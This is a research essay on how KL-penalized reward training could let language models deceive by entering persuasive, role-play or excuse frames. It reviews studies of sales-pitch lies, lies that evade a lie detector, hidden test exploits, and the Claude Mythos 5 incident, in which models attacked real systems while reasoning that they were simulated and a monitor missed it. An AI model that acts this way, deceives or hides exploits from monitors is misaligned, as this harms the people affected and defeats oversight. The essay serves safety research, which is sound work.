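The prompt in El and Zou's experiment asked for a sales pitch, so the models did not have to choose a persuasive frame themselves. The KL penalty compares the policy and the reference given the same prompt, so entering a frame that the prompt already sets adds nothing to the penalty. In the supplement example, a request for an advertisement would reduce the KL divergence required for ten false claims from 6.8 nats to 2.2 nats, the part that comes from continuing within the frame. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would then make all ten claims false in 47 percent of its advertisements, compared with fewer than 1 percent of its answers without the request.

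Whether anyone is deceived depends on who reads the result. A user who asks for a ghost story and reads it knows it is fiction. A user who asks for an advertisement also knows the claims are invented, but the customers who read it may not know that a model made them up. In the comments on *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 post about reward training, a person who ghostwrites business presentations reports asking Anthropic's model Claude to remove caveats, which clients dislike, and strengthen the positive claims. Claude complies, sometimes beyond what the evidence supports, and the client's audience never sees the instructions.

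A company can also set the frame for its own customers. Liang and colleagues gave several models prompts in which the assistant had to serve both the user, who wanted honest advice, and an institution with its own commercial interests. Every kind of misleading language they measured became more common. For instance, unverified claims rose by about 26 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompting alone produced these increases, which is some evidence that a frame can lower the KL penalty for continuing deceptively.

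User-supplied frames are a serious source of deception that incurs little KL penalty, but they differ from frames the policy enters by choosing its own opening tokens. Whoever selects the training prompts decides how often a user-supplied frame appears. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective also treats each prompt separately, so rewarding false claims in requested advertisements would not change the answers to plain questions. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so it might start making false claims in those answers too.

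### Excuses in reasoning that nobody reads

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge may score only the answer. A frame in the reasoning then avoids the disclosure objection, since neither the judge nor the reader sees a label. For example, a model might reason that a question is a test, where made-up figures are acceptable, and then state such figures without qualification. Entering the frame adds to the KL penalty if the penalty covers the reasoning, but not if it covers only the answer, given the reasoning.

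Reward can reinforce such reasoning even though the judge never reads it. In El and Zou's experiment, the models wrote their thoughts before each message. The audience saw only the message, but the researchers trained the models on both.

Models do invent frames of this kind. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models that had learned to reason from mathematics, code and similar problems. When given harmful requests, these models often assumed, without being told so, that the user had a harmless purpose or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85 percent of the cases where such an assumption led to a harmful answer, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful in the same reasoning. One model's training data contained none of the phrases typical of these assumptions, so the model had not copied them from there. This is evidence that models make such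 assumptions and that unsafe answers follow. However, the study concerns compliance with requests, not deception, and training had not rewarded the assumptions in the situations where they appeared.

Betley (2026) argues in *RL creates split personas* that reward training could give a model different characters for different contexts, each with beliefs as well as values. The argument starts from the idea, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), that a language model learns to imitate many characters and later training brings out one of them, a helpful assistant. According to Betley, if some training tasks reward cheating, the model learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like those tasks. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the lesson specific to those situations.

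One such belief is "this is a simulation". Training tasks might let a model score by attacking real computers on the internet, where honest methods are harder and no attack ever lowers the reward. A well-behaved model would stop if it concluded that the computers were real, which could only lose it reward, but it would carry on if it concluded that they were simulated. Training therefore reinforces the belief that they are simulated, whether or not it is true.

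Betley's explanation is that a model would make excuses, instead of openly deciding to misbehave, because the starting model is more likely to write an excuse. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something wrong, so training rarely samples that sentence and cannot reinforce it. A KL penalty would add to this preference, because writing the rarer open admission would incur a larger penalty.

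Betley is quite confident that this way of seeing the problem makes sense but calls it far from proven, and the post reports no new experiments. Betley is less sure about extensions of the idea. Models trained with more reward also talk more about whoever or whatever grades them, but Betley puts only about a 30 percent probability on "the grader would want this" being another all-purpose excuse.

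The main rival explanation is that a single character has learned to please the grader. OpenAI found that its model's behaviour followed the grader's preferences more closely as reward training went on, while the model's sensitivity to other authorities changed less. One commenter added that reasoning about the grader seems to earn more reward even when there is no misbehaviour to excuse, so training may reinforce it simply because it is useful. In reply, Betley suggested testing this by training a model to use simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then checking whether the model explains this by what the grader wants. The two accounts have similar consequences for deception, since the model's honesty depends on context under either one.

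Another commenter suggested that a model which writes "this is a simulation" is producing its own trigger, and that the misbehaving character strengthens as more such text accumulates. This closely resembles incurring a KL penalty to enter a context where the reference model deceives. The same commenter noticed that a model in the middle of a cheat often answers honestly when asked a simple question, such as whether it is doing what it should be doing. Betley expected this, because no rewarded cheating episode contains such a question. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that asking a model about its honesty is a poor test of how it behaves inside the frame.

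### The simulation excuse in a real case

Betley's example came from security tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, which concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

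The strongest evidence concerns a model called Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this at about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers also replayed a point just before the model committed to an attack and added signs that the target was real. The model mentioned that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably kept it from that attack.

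These findings fit the claim that context can change which conclusion a model reaches from the same evidence. The stated belief may also have been partly incidental to the model's actions, since shifting it barely changed them. In a simulated replication, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This suggests a closer link between stated belief and action, although in that setting the statement was true.

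Anthropic also reports evidence against the simplest version of Betley's argument. If reward training steadily favoured such excuses, they should have become more common during training. The researchers found biased reasoning in training runs, but its rate did not rise, and they could not identify a single root cause. Newer models showed less of it, and more alignment training reduced it. Betley's mechanism could still operate in particular tasks that reward cheating, but these results give no sign that it dominated training as a whole.

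Reading the model's reasoning may not solve the problem. Anthropic tested a monitor, an AI system that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor missed the incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A judge can score an answer more accurately when the reasoning truthfully labels it as a story, but a judge that accepts a false excuse may be more lenient than one that never saw the reasoning.

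The argument that a policy can deceive at a low KL penalty by choosing its own frame therefore depends mainly on persuasive text and on excuses in reasoning. Labelled fiction matters only where the label goes missing. For persuasion, there is good evidence that judges reward false claims and that customers make worse choices as a result. Excuses are better hidden, but the evidence so far links them more to harmful actions and unsafe answers than to false statements.

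## Do reference models really become less honest after a frame?

The supplement example relies on invented numbers for the reference model. The model opens one answer in a hundred like an advertisement, and after that opening each claim has an 80 percent chance of being false, instead of 5 percent. If real reference models almost never produce such openings, or stay accurate after them, a frame does little to reduce the KL penalty for deceiving. There is a fair amount of mostly indirect evidence about accuracy after a frame, but very little about how often frames appear.

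### Many speakers in one model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. All kinds of people wrote that text, so predicting it well requires inferring from the words so far who is probably writing. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can write such a story must have some representation of how one person misleads another.

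Even after training has brought out the assistant character, a model can still take on other characters. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and started its reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a common example in writing about dangerous AI. It planned to hide this goal, then gave an ordinary answer that did not mention it. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, so the model probably took it from stories about AI. The supplied words were enough to bring out a character that conceals things, but they already described concealment, and the test does not show how often the model would write them itself.

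Wolf and colleagues give this picture a formal version. Sorting the sources of the model's text into badly behaved and well-behaved ones, and adding up each group, gives the mixture of a deceptive and an honest speaker described earlier. After a stretch of text s, Bayes' rule turns the deceptive speaker's initial weight α into new odds:

α(s) / (1 − α(s)) = [α / (1 − α)] · [ρ_D(s) / ρ_H(s)]

A frame therefore works to the extent that the deceptive speaker is more likely than the honest one to write it. Let δ be the smallest average amount, in nats, by which each further sentence from the deceptive speaker raises the log-odds. In the supplement example with a hidden speaker, δ is about 1.9 nats per claim, so log-odds that start at −4.6 reach zero after two or three claims.

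Assistant training may change both α and δ. Wolf and colleagues regard base models as easy to provoke into bad behaviour and focus on models with alignment training, which lowers α. They also report preliminary signs that this training raises δ. If that holds for deception, a reference model with this training would produce deceptive frames less often than a base model, but would become deceptive faster once a frame had begun.

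### How few words set the course of an answer

The clearest measurements of a base model changing its behavior concern refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama produced harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time and Gemma 85.4 percent. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. "I apologize" alone brought both down to about 14 percent. Nobody had trained these models to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text what usually follows an apology.

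This is a switch towards safety, and it may be easier to produce than a switch towards deceit, because a response that begins "I cannot" is already a refusal, while one that begins as a sales pitch can still be truthful about the product.

Qi and colleagues also inserted the apology that serves as the frame, so their results do not show how many nats of divergence a policy would need to produce it. Safe answers already required little divergence in these models. If Llama had the same 31.4 percent chance of answering each instruction safely, a policy could answer safely every time with a divergence of only 1.2 nats, with or without an apology.

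Qi and colleagues then compared each base model with its safety-trained version, token by token, on harmful answers that another model had written. The two models' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. The researchers attribute this to training, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening and so gets almost no training signal about what to do after one. After such an opening, the trained model predicts much the same text as the base model.

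If honesty training is as shallow as this safety training, a reference model trained for honesty would stay honest after its usual openings but return to the base model's habits after unusual ones. A developer would then be unable to rely on such a model to be honest in every context. Qi and colleagues tested harmful instructions, though, and honesty may not behave the same way.

Later work extends the pattern beyond safety. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the trained model and its reference was largest in the early tokens and shrank as the answer went on. The differences that judges respond to also seem to appear early in an answer. A reward model trained on only the first 40 percent of each answer scored 76.35 percent on a standard test of such models, compared with 75.85 percent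 for one trained on whole answers. When trained on only the first 25 percent, the reward model scored 69.92 percent.

The divergence need not come at the very start, however. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model first assesses the user's intent, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. Its divergence from the same model before training, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded during the reply. For a model that reasons before it answers, a frame could therefore appear anywhere in the reasoning, and a check of the first few tokens might miss it.

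### False answers under different prompts

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) directly tested the truthfulness of the largest version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" They tried several different introductory texts before the questions. People then judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "No comment" counts as true but uninformative.

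| Introductory text | True answers | Informative answers | False share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 89% |
| Trivia questions and answers | 20.4% | 97.6% | 81% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 75% |
| Long-form answers | 35.7% | 86.9% | 72% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 69% |
| Instruction to be helpful and truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 66% |

The share of true answers varies more than fourfold with context, but much of that variation comes from how often the model gives noncommittal answers. With the helpful introduction, 21.4 percent of answers were both true and informative, slightly fewer than the 23.4 percent with no introduction.

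How much a frame reduces the KL divergence of each false claim depends on how much likelier it makes a false answer. The conspiracy theorist introduction raises the false share from 71.1 percent with no introduction to 87.5 percent, which would reduce the divergence by only 0.21 nats per claim. If entering the frame added 4.6 nats, the frame would reduce the total divergence only from the 23rd false claim onward, compared with the second in the supplement example. The reduction is small because GPT-3 was already wrong most of the time, and on such topics false claims need little divergence even without a frame.

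These figures are a rough guide to probabilities. Lin and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so 71.1 percent is the share of questions it answered falsely, and the chance of a false answer to any one question might be quite different. They also kept 437 of the questions because this model tended to get them wrong, although the three main conditions rank in the same order on the other 380. Many of the false answers may be plain errors, since the test does not establish that GPT-3 had the correct answer available.

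A better comparison would use facts that the model states correctly in some contexts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) comes closer. It tests Minerva-7B, a small open model, on 25 facts, framing the same falsehoods in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, the model answered wrongly on 18 of the 25. Under the other four framings, it was wrong on one to four. If the share of errors is read as a probability, going from 3 errors to 18 saves 1.8 nats per false claim, so three such claims would more than offset a 4.6-nat frame. However, the prompts supplied the falsehoods, whereas a policy that frames its own answer would have to write them. Every prompt also ended by asking for the fact, which gave the model a chance to correct itself.

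More recent studies mostly test models that have already learned to follow instructions. These are relevant because reinforcement learning often starts from such a model and uses it as the reference. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) first elicits what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got an honesty score of only 56 percent. Many models, including Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a score of 60 percent, later admitted that they had been dishonest. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), prompts assign roles such as "spin doctor" or "coverup operator", with 150 answers for each role. An AI judge found the model fully in role in 58 percent of answers for the eight deceptive roles, compared with 74 percent for seven honest ones. The range among the deceptive roles was wide, from 31 percent for the coverup operator to 84 percent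 for the gatekeeper. (This measures how well the model plays the part, and a spin doctor can do the job without a single false statement.)

A model that says false things in a role might also have come to treat them as true, in which case the definition of deception used here would not apply. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with historical characters, such as Darwin asserting that light travels through the ether. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether it represents a statement as true. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. The researchers acknowledge that the probes might be tracking how plausible a statement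 sounds instead of its truth. But the fine-tuned model's behaviour also suggested that it had not come to believe the false claims, since it stood by them only 14 percent of the time when told that many experts disagreed.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives a small example of the same separation. After an instruction to lie about the capital of Australia, a Llama model's intermediate predictions settled on Canberra, then shifted among several wrong cities before the model answered Melbourne. So a frame can change what a model says while leaving its information about the truth largely intact, which makes the answer deceptive if the reader does not know about the role. The low rate of standing by false claims also suggests that the reference model may return to the truth if the reader objects. A policy that kept deceiving would then incur a further KL penalty.

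The evidence on sales pitches, the frame in the supplement example, is less alarming. In El and Zou's experiment, an AI checker flagged only about 1 to 2 percent of the pitches written before training. A trained model described a watch case as silicone, but the untrained model had avoided misstating the material by not mentioning it. *Toolflation* (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of software tools to attract buyers. One of the five seller models produced final descriptions with several times more unsupported claims than the vendors' originals, while the other four models' descriptions stayed close to the originals. Neither result comes from a base model, whose advertisements would presumably resemble those on the internet more closely. But the results count against assuming that a selling frame makes 80 percent of claims false in every reference model.

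### Whether one lie makes the next likelier

The KL penalty for a long deception also depends on whether false claims tend to occur together. In the supplement example, the penalty for ten false claims was 30 nats when they were independent slips in an ordinary answer, but only 6.8 nats when they came from a hidden deceptive speaker.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested this in the base model Llama-3-8B. They gave it simple sentences about which languages people speak and measured the probability of the correct final word in the last one. After two false sentences, that probability was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. The hidden speaker in the supplement example produces a smaller drop, by a factor of about 2.3. When the researchers shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false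 statements, the correct word became more probable again even after false sentences, so the model had not lost the information.

Their explanation is that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model predicts better if it tracks whether a text is truthful. When they trained small models on invented data with this property, the models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal distinction between true and false.

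The evidence that real text has this property is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues counted events labelled "certain-false" in 2,913 news articles and found that two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would contain a "certain-false" event. The clustering of these labels is therefore weak evidence that lies cluster.

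The Llama-3-8B result has another possible explanation. All the sentences had the same form, so after two wrong languages the model may have picked up a pattern of naming wrong languages that wouldn't extend to other topics. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence for a switch that does extend across topics. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on either true or false answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39 to 74 percent after training on true answers and fell to 10 percent after training on false ones.

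Part of the rise may reflect a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer to these questions. On a separate set of misconceptions about new topics, training on true answers raised the share only from 54 to 59 percent, within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The experiment shows that unrelated falsehoods share some common cause inside the model, but because it changed the model's weights, it does not show that a few false sentences in an answer would activate that cause.

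Agreement with a mistaken user seems to arise in a similar way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from earlier text to later positions. Most of these heads already contributed to such agreement in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction training left the later ones almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest early ones. This kind of falsehood already depends on context in the base model, and may depend on it more in a reference model trained as an assistant.

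### How to price a frame

No published study appears to have measured both the KL penalty for entering a deceptive frame and the KL penalty for deceiving once inside it in the same model. Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities could measure both, including anyone using an open model.

The measurement starts with a set of ordinary prompts and a definition of the frame, such as "the first 20 tokens read like an advertisement". A classifier should be given only those tokens. If it were given the whole answer, it might identify advertisements by their false claims, which would make the frame seem more deceptive than it is. The probability of the frame, P(f), is the share of the reference model's answers whose openings the classifier accepts. It has to include all equivalent openings. The probability of one particular sentence is easy to compute exactly, but using it would greatly overstate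 the KL penalty for entering the frame.

Simple sampling works well for common frames. Estimating P(f) to within about 30 percent, or 0.3 nats, takes roughly 1,100 answers if the frame opens one answer in a hundred, and about 11 million if it opens one in a million. If none of 1,000 answers opens with the frame, its probability is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, so entering it adds at least 5.8 nats to the KL divergence.

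Importance sampling makes rare frames affordable. Researchers generate openings from a different distribution q that produces the frame often, for instance the same reference model with a request for an advertisement added to the prompt. They then remove the request, compute how likely the reference model is to write each opening y after the original prompt x, and correct for the difference:

P(f) ≈ average over samples of [ρ(y|x) / q(y)], counting zero for any y outside the frame

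If q resembles the reference's own advertisements well enough that the standard deviation of these terms is three times their mean, about 100 samples give the same precision as the 11 million.

The estimate of P(f) will usually be too low if q rarely produces openings that the reference often produces. For example, if the reference usually starts selling with a friendly anecdote and q writes only slogans, the frame will look safer than it is. Using several different requests helps, and so does drawing some samples from the reference itself. The correction should cover only the opening, because over a long answer the ratios multiply and a handful of samples can dominate the average.

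Next, the reference model continues from these openings under the original prompt, with each opening weighted by its ratio. A grader then has to count the false claims in the continuations. The grading instructions in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) are a useful template because they require the grader to list every factual claim and check it against known facts. They do not count omission or steering as false claims, so a penalty estimate based on them would leave out paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Asking the reference model the same questions plainly shows which false claims contradict something it can state correctly.

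The KL needed to keep deceiving depends on how often false claims occur together in the same answer, which their average share doesn't show. Ten false claims in a row may be too rare to observe directly, especially in ordinary answers, so researchers can estimate the probability in stages. They can collect answers whose first claim is false, have the reference model continue each one many times, measure how often the second claim is false, and repeat from the answers where both are false. Adding up −log of the rate at each stage gives the KL needed for the whole series. Doing this for both framed and ordinary answers would also show whether one false claim makes the next more likely even without a frame.

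The total KL for a framed answer is the KL from entering the frame plus the KL from the continuation, and it should be compared with the total for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Both totals should be calculated for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a frame has probability 0.1 on half of the prompts and one in 100,000 on the rest. Pooling all the answers gives a probability of 5 percent and an apparent entry KL of 3.0 nats. A policy that used the frame on every prompt would have an average entry KL of 6.9 nats, while one that used it only where it is common would have an entry KL of 2.3 nats on each of those prompts.

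## Do trained policies pay once and then deceive?

Measurements of a reference model can show that deception would add little to the KL penalty once the policy is in a context where the reference deceives, but not that training would find such a context. Testing that requires training a policy and measuring where it diverges from the reference. In the closest experiment, the policy incurred a large KL penalty at the start of a conversation and almost none afterwards, but it had learned to stay silent rather than to deceive. Experiments with actual deception have not yet shown a policy entering such a context to reduce the KL penalty on its lies.

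### Why an imitator leaves room for a switch

The silence experiment accompanies Cohen and colleagues' theorem about an idealised imitator. The proof explains how incurring a KL penalty once can be enough.

The imitator is a mixture of all computer programs that can predict someone's next action. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. Bayes' rule then updates the weights using data from a trusted person.

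For any program in the mixture and any event E that has never happened, we can write a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the maximum reward. The twin is at most Δ bits longer than the original. The extra bits describe the reward and E, set how much reward to aim for, and include a small fixed amount of code for the search. So the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

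Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. Every program has such a twin, and together the twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E first occurs. The mixture bound that covered the deceptive speaker therefore covers the reward-seeking policy too, with 2^−Δ as its weight:

KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ Δ · log 2 nats

however long the policy keeps going after E. (The published theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. In bits this makes no difference, because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. In nats, the proof gives 0.69Δ and the printed formula 1.44Δ, which is still true but about twice as loose. For a Δ of 20 bits, the two figures are 13.9 and 28.9 nats.)

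More data helps only because events that have already happened are no longer new, so E has to be more complicated. But simple new events keep occurring. The proof uses the moment when the agent's history reaches a certain length, such as a trillion steps. This event is simple because a large round number takes few bits to write down.

The bound is less alarming for a single answer, because fifty characters of ordinary program text are 400 bits, or 277 nats, far more than any of the framed deceptions in the supplement example required. The bound matters more for an agent that acts for years, because the same fixed number of nats covers everything the agent does after the event.

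The theorem needs an event that the model's data never covered, so that nothing in the data counts against a sudden switch. A deceptive frame depends on nearly the opposite, a kind of text that the data cover well. If a reference model writes false claims in advertisements, it does so because its data contain many false advertisements. The theorem therefore does not show that real models contain such frames, and filling the gaps in a model's data would not remove them.

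### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, as the reference for a policy that played a teacher in a chat. The base model also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

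The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. So they built a network that capped total divergence per episode at either 10 or 20 nats and determined how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

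With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher stopped talking. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, and empty turns are so short that many fit into an episode. The policy used a large part of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model gave further empty turns a high probability, so continued silence added very little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns and again added divergence essentially only once. With 10 nats, the policy could not adopt the new spacing or make sure that every turn was empty, but it still used nearly the whole budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

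The network's design may explain some of the early budget use, because its target at the start of training was one sixteenth of the remaining budget per token. A policy that always met this target would use almost two thirds of its budget in the first 16 tokens. But the initial target cannot explain why the silence lasted once little of the budget was left.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the divergence available per token had halved. A longer conversation leaves more room for such replies after the switch. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

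The policies also got worse as conversation partners. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat policy in 84.7 percent of pairs and over the 20-nat policy in 88.7 percent. It chose the 10-nat policy over the 20-nat policy in 82.3 percent. It also rated the base model's teacher as more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat policy in 71 percent of pairs, and than the 20-nat policy in 96 percent.

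These results come from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run as insufficiently optimised because it earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it makes sense for studying what successful training leads to, but it is also evidence about how reliably training finds a low-KL route.

The main limitation is that the teacher was silent rather than deceptive. It made no false statements, and nothing suggests that it gave the student a false belief. Silence is also unusually easy to continue, because blank lines are all alike and base models readily extend a repeated pattern, whereas ten false claims about a supplement have to be ten different sentences. So the experiment is good evidence that reward training can find a behaviour that the reference model is unlikely to start but likely to continue. It is only weak evidence that deception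 is such a behaviour for a real reference model.

### Lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied deception itself. They built about 65,000 examples in which a company's assistant has several facts in its instructions and someone asks about one of them. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the facts in the instructions, which the model can see.

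Cundy and Gleave designed the reward to favour undetected lies. They ran a lie detector, a probe of the model's internal activations, on the deceptive answers in the dataset. A lie was worth 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while a truthful answer was worth 1 point. They turned these values into simulated preferences and trained a reward model on them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The reference was the same Llama model after one round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

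The effect of the KL coefficient β depended on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught about 68 percent, roughly 90 percent of the policy's answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and the rate of deception fell towards zero as β rose. When it caught about 91 percent, β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that too few undetected lies remained in the data for the reward model to learn their value. If so, the policy would have had little incentive to lie even under a weak penalty.

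A KL penalty towards a mostly honest reference can therefore keep a policy honest even when the judge rewards lies. But at the usual β of 0.1, with a detector that caught only 57 percent of lies, 93 percent of the trained policy's answers were lies.

The policy had little need of a frame to lie. Its answers were at most 103 tokens long and typically had to misstate one thing, and in the supplement example a frame increases the total divergence when there is only one false claim. Suppose the reference lied in 5 percent of its answers. The true figure is uncertain, but the original Llama model lied in 22 percent, partly because some instructions told it that outsiders were forcing it to lie. At 5 percent, lying every time would require 3.0 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.3 points of reward at β = 0.1, while an undetected lie received about one point more than the truth.

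At β = 0.001, something that looks like a frame did appear. Every answer opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", then filled in a few phrases from the instructions. The opening is arguably a frame, because it marks the text as a cautious early report. But a lower KL penalty is unlikely to be the reason it spread. At that β, an opening that the reference would write once in a hundred million answers takes less than 0.02 points off the reward, so training puts almost no pressure on the policy to reduce the penalty.

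The answers at β = 0.1 are also evidence against the idea that the template reduced the KL penalty for lying, since they were much more varied and fluent. If the template had spread because the reference often lies after it, it should have been just as common among the lies at this higher β. Small differences in score matter more when β is lower, so the template looks like a collapse onto whatever wording the reward model scored highest. It may also have helped hide the lies from the detector, since Cundy and Gleave found that unusual wording can fool it. One could check by starting the reference's answers with the template and counting how often it goes on to lie. If it lies no more often than after its own openings, the template does not reduce the KL penalty for lying.

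### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported experiments in which a KL penalty led models to cheat without any lead-up in the reasoning. This counts against the hope that a reader could catch a deceptive policy by looking for the frame it would have to write first.

The researchers trained open models on coding problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time. The tests had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers described these flaws in the instructions and asked the models not to exploit them, but based the reward on passing the tests.

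Without a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32b learned to exploit the flaws and described the exploits in its reasoning. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it still exploited them, but its reasoning read like an honest attempt at the problem. This difference appeared in all three random seeds. In a single seed with Qwen-2.5-32b, the reasoning failed to match the exploit about 70 percent of the time without the penalty and nearly always with it. Anyone who relied on this reasoning would be misled about how the program passed, so it is deceptive even though the model didn't give a false answer to a question.

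UK AISI favours the explanation that the KL penalty suppresses the incriminating sentences. The reference model normally reasons about how to solve the problem, so planning an exploit diverges from it. The exploits were also easy enough for the trained model to carry out without planning. The reasoning diverged much less from the reference in the runs where it left out the exploit.

The policy avoided the KL penalty for entering a context where the reference model deceives, and accepted a higher penalty on the exploit itself. The penalty on a short exploit is small, so entering such a context first can't reduce it by much. Suppose that planning an exploit adds 10 nats and the exploit then adds almost none, while writing the exploit after innocent reasoning adds 6. The unannounced exploit then has the lower total. These numbers are invented, because UK AISI did not measure the two routes separately.

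In one run, UK AISI applied the KL penalty to the final code but not to the reasoning. The share of exploits without a plan to cheat fell only by about half, to roughly 50 percent. Under the framing argument, nearly every exploit should have come with a plan, because planning added nothing to the penalty and could have made the exploit more likely under the reference model. The share was still well above that in the Olmo runs with no penalty, so the suppression of reasoning tokens cannot fully explain the missing plans either.

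There are at least two possible reasons. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the code, so holding the code close to the reference may hold the reasoning close too. Second, UK AISI applied the penalty as a term in the training loss, as in GRPO. Tang and Munos showed that such a loss leaves out a token's effect on later divergence, so a plan in the reasoning would get no credit for lowering the KL penalty on the exploit code.

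Penalizing concealment directly worked better. A successful exploit earned 4 points, and when the researchers took off half a point if the reasoning concealed it, the reasoning became almost fully faithful. They worry that a model might learn to satisfy the AI judge that checks this. Models that reasoned openly about exploits also misbehaved about three times as often on other tests as models that concealed them.

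The experiments are small, and the same three exploits worked on every problem, so they were easy to memorize. But more capable models may not need to write out harder exploits either. When UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known flaws and no room to reason, the models could almost always find the exploits. A monitor that looks for excuses or changes of genre could miss this kind of cheating completely.

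### Where reward training changes an answer

If policies incurred most of their KL penalty at the start of an answer, they should give most later tokens nearly the same probabilities as the reference does. Something like this happens in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with rewards for correct answers. It measured the difference at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

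In one trained version, which had no KL penalty, more than 83 percent of token positions had almost the same probabilities as in the base model. In the other, trained with tighter limits on each update, more than 98 percent did. The differences were largest near the beginning of an answer, shrank through the middle and grew slightly at the end.

Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between the models. They let the base model write an answer, but where the two models disagreed strongly, they drew the next token from the trained model, up to a set number of swaps. With the more constrained version, fewer than 40 effective swaps per answer, or about 4 percent of the tokens, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 8 to 25 percent, matching the trained model. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8 percent.

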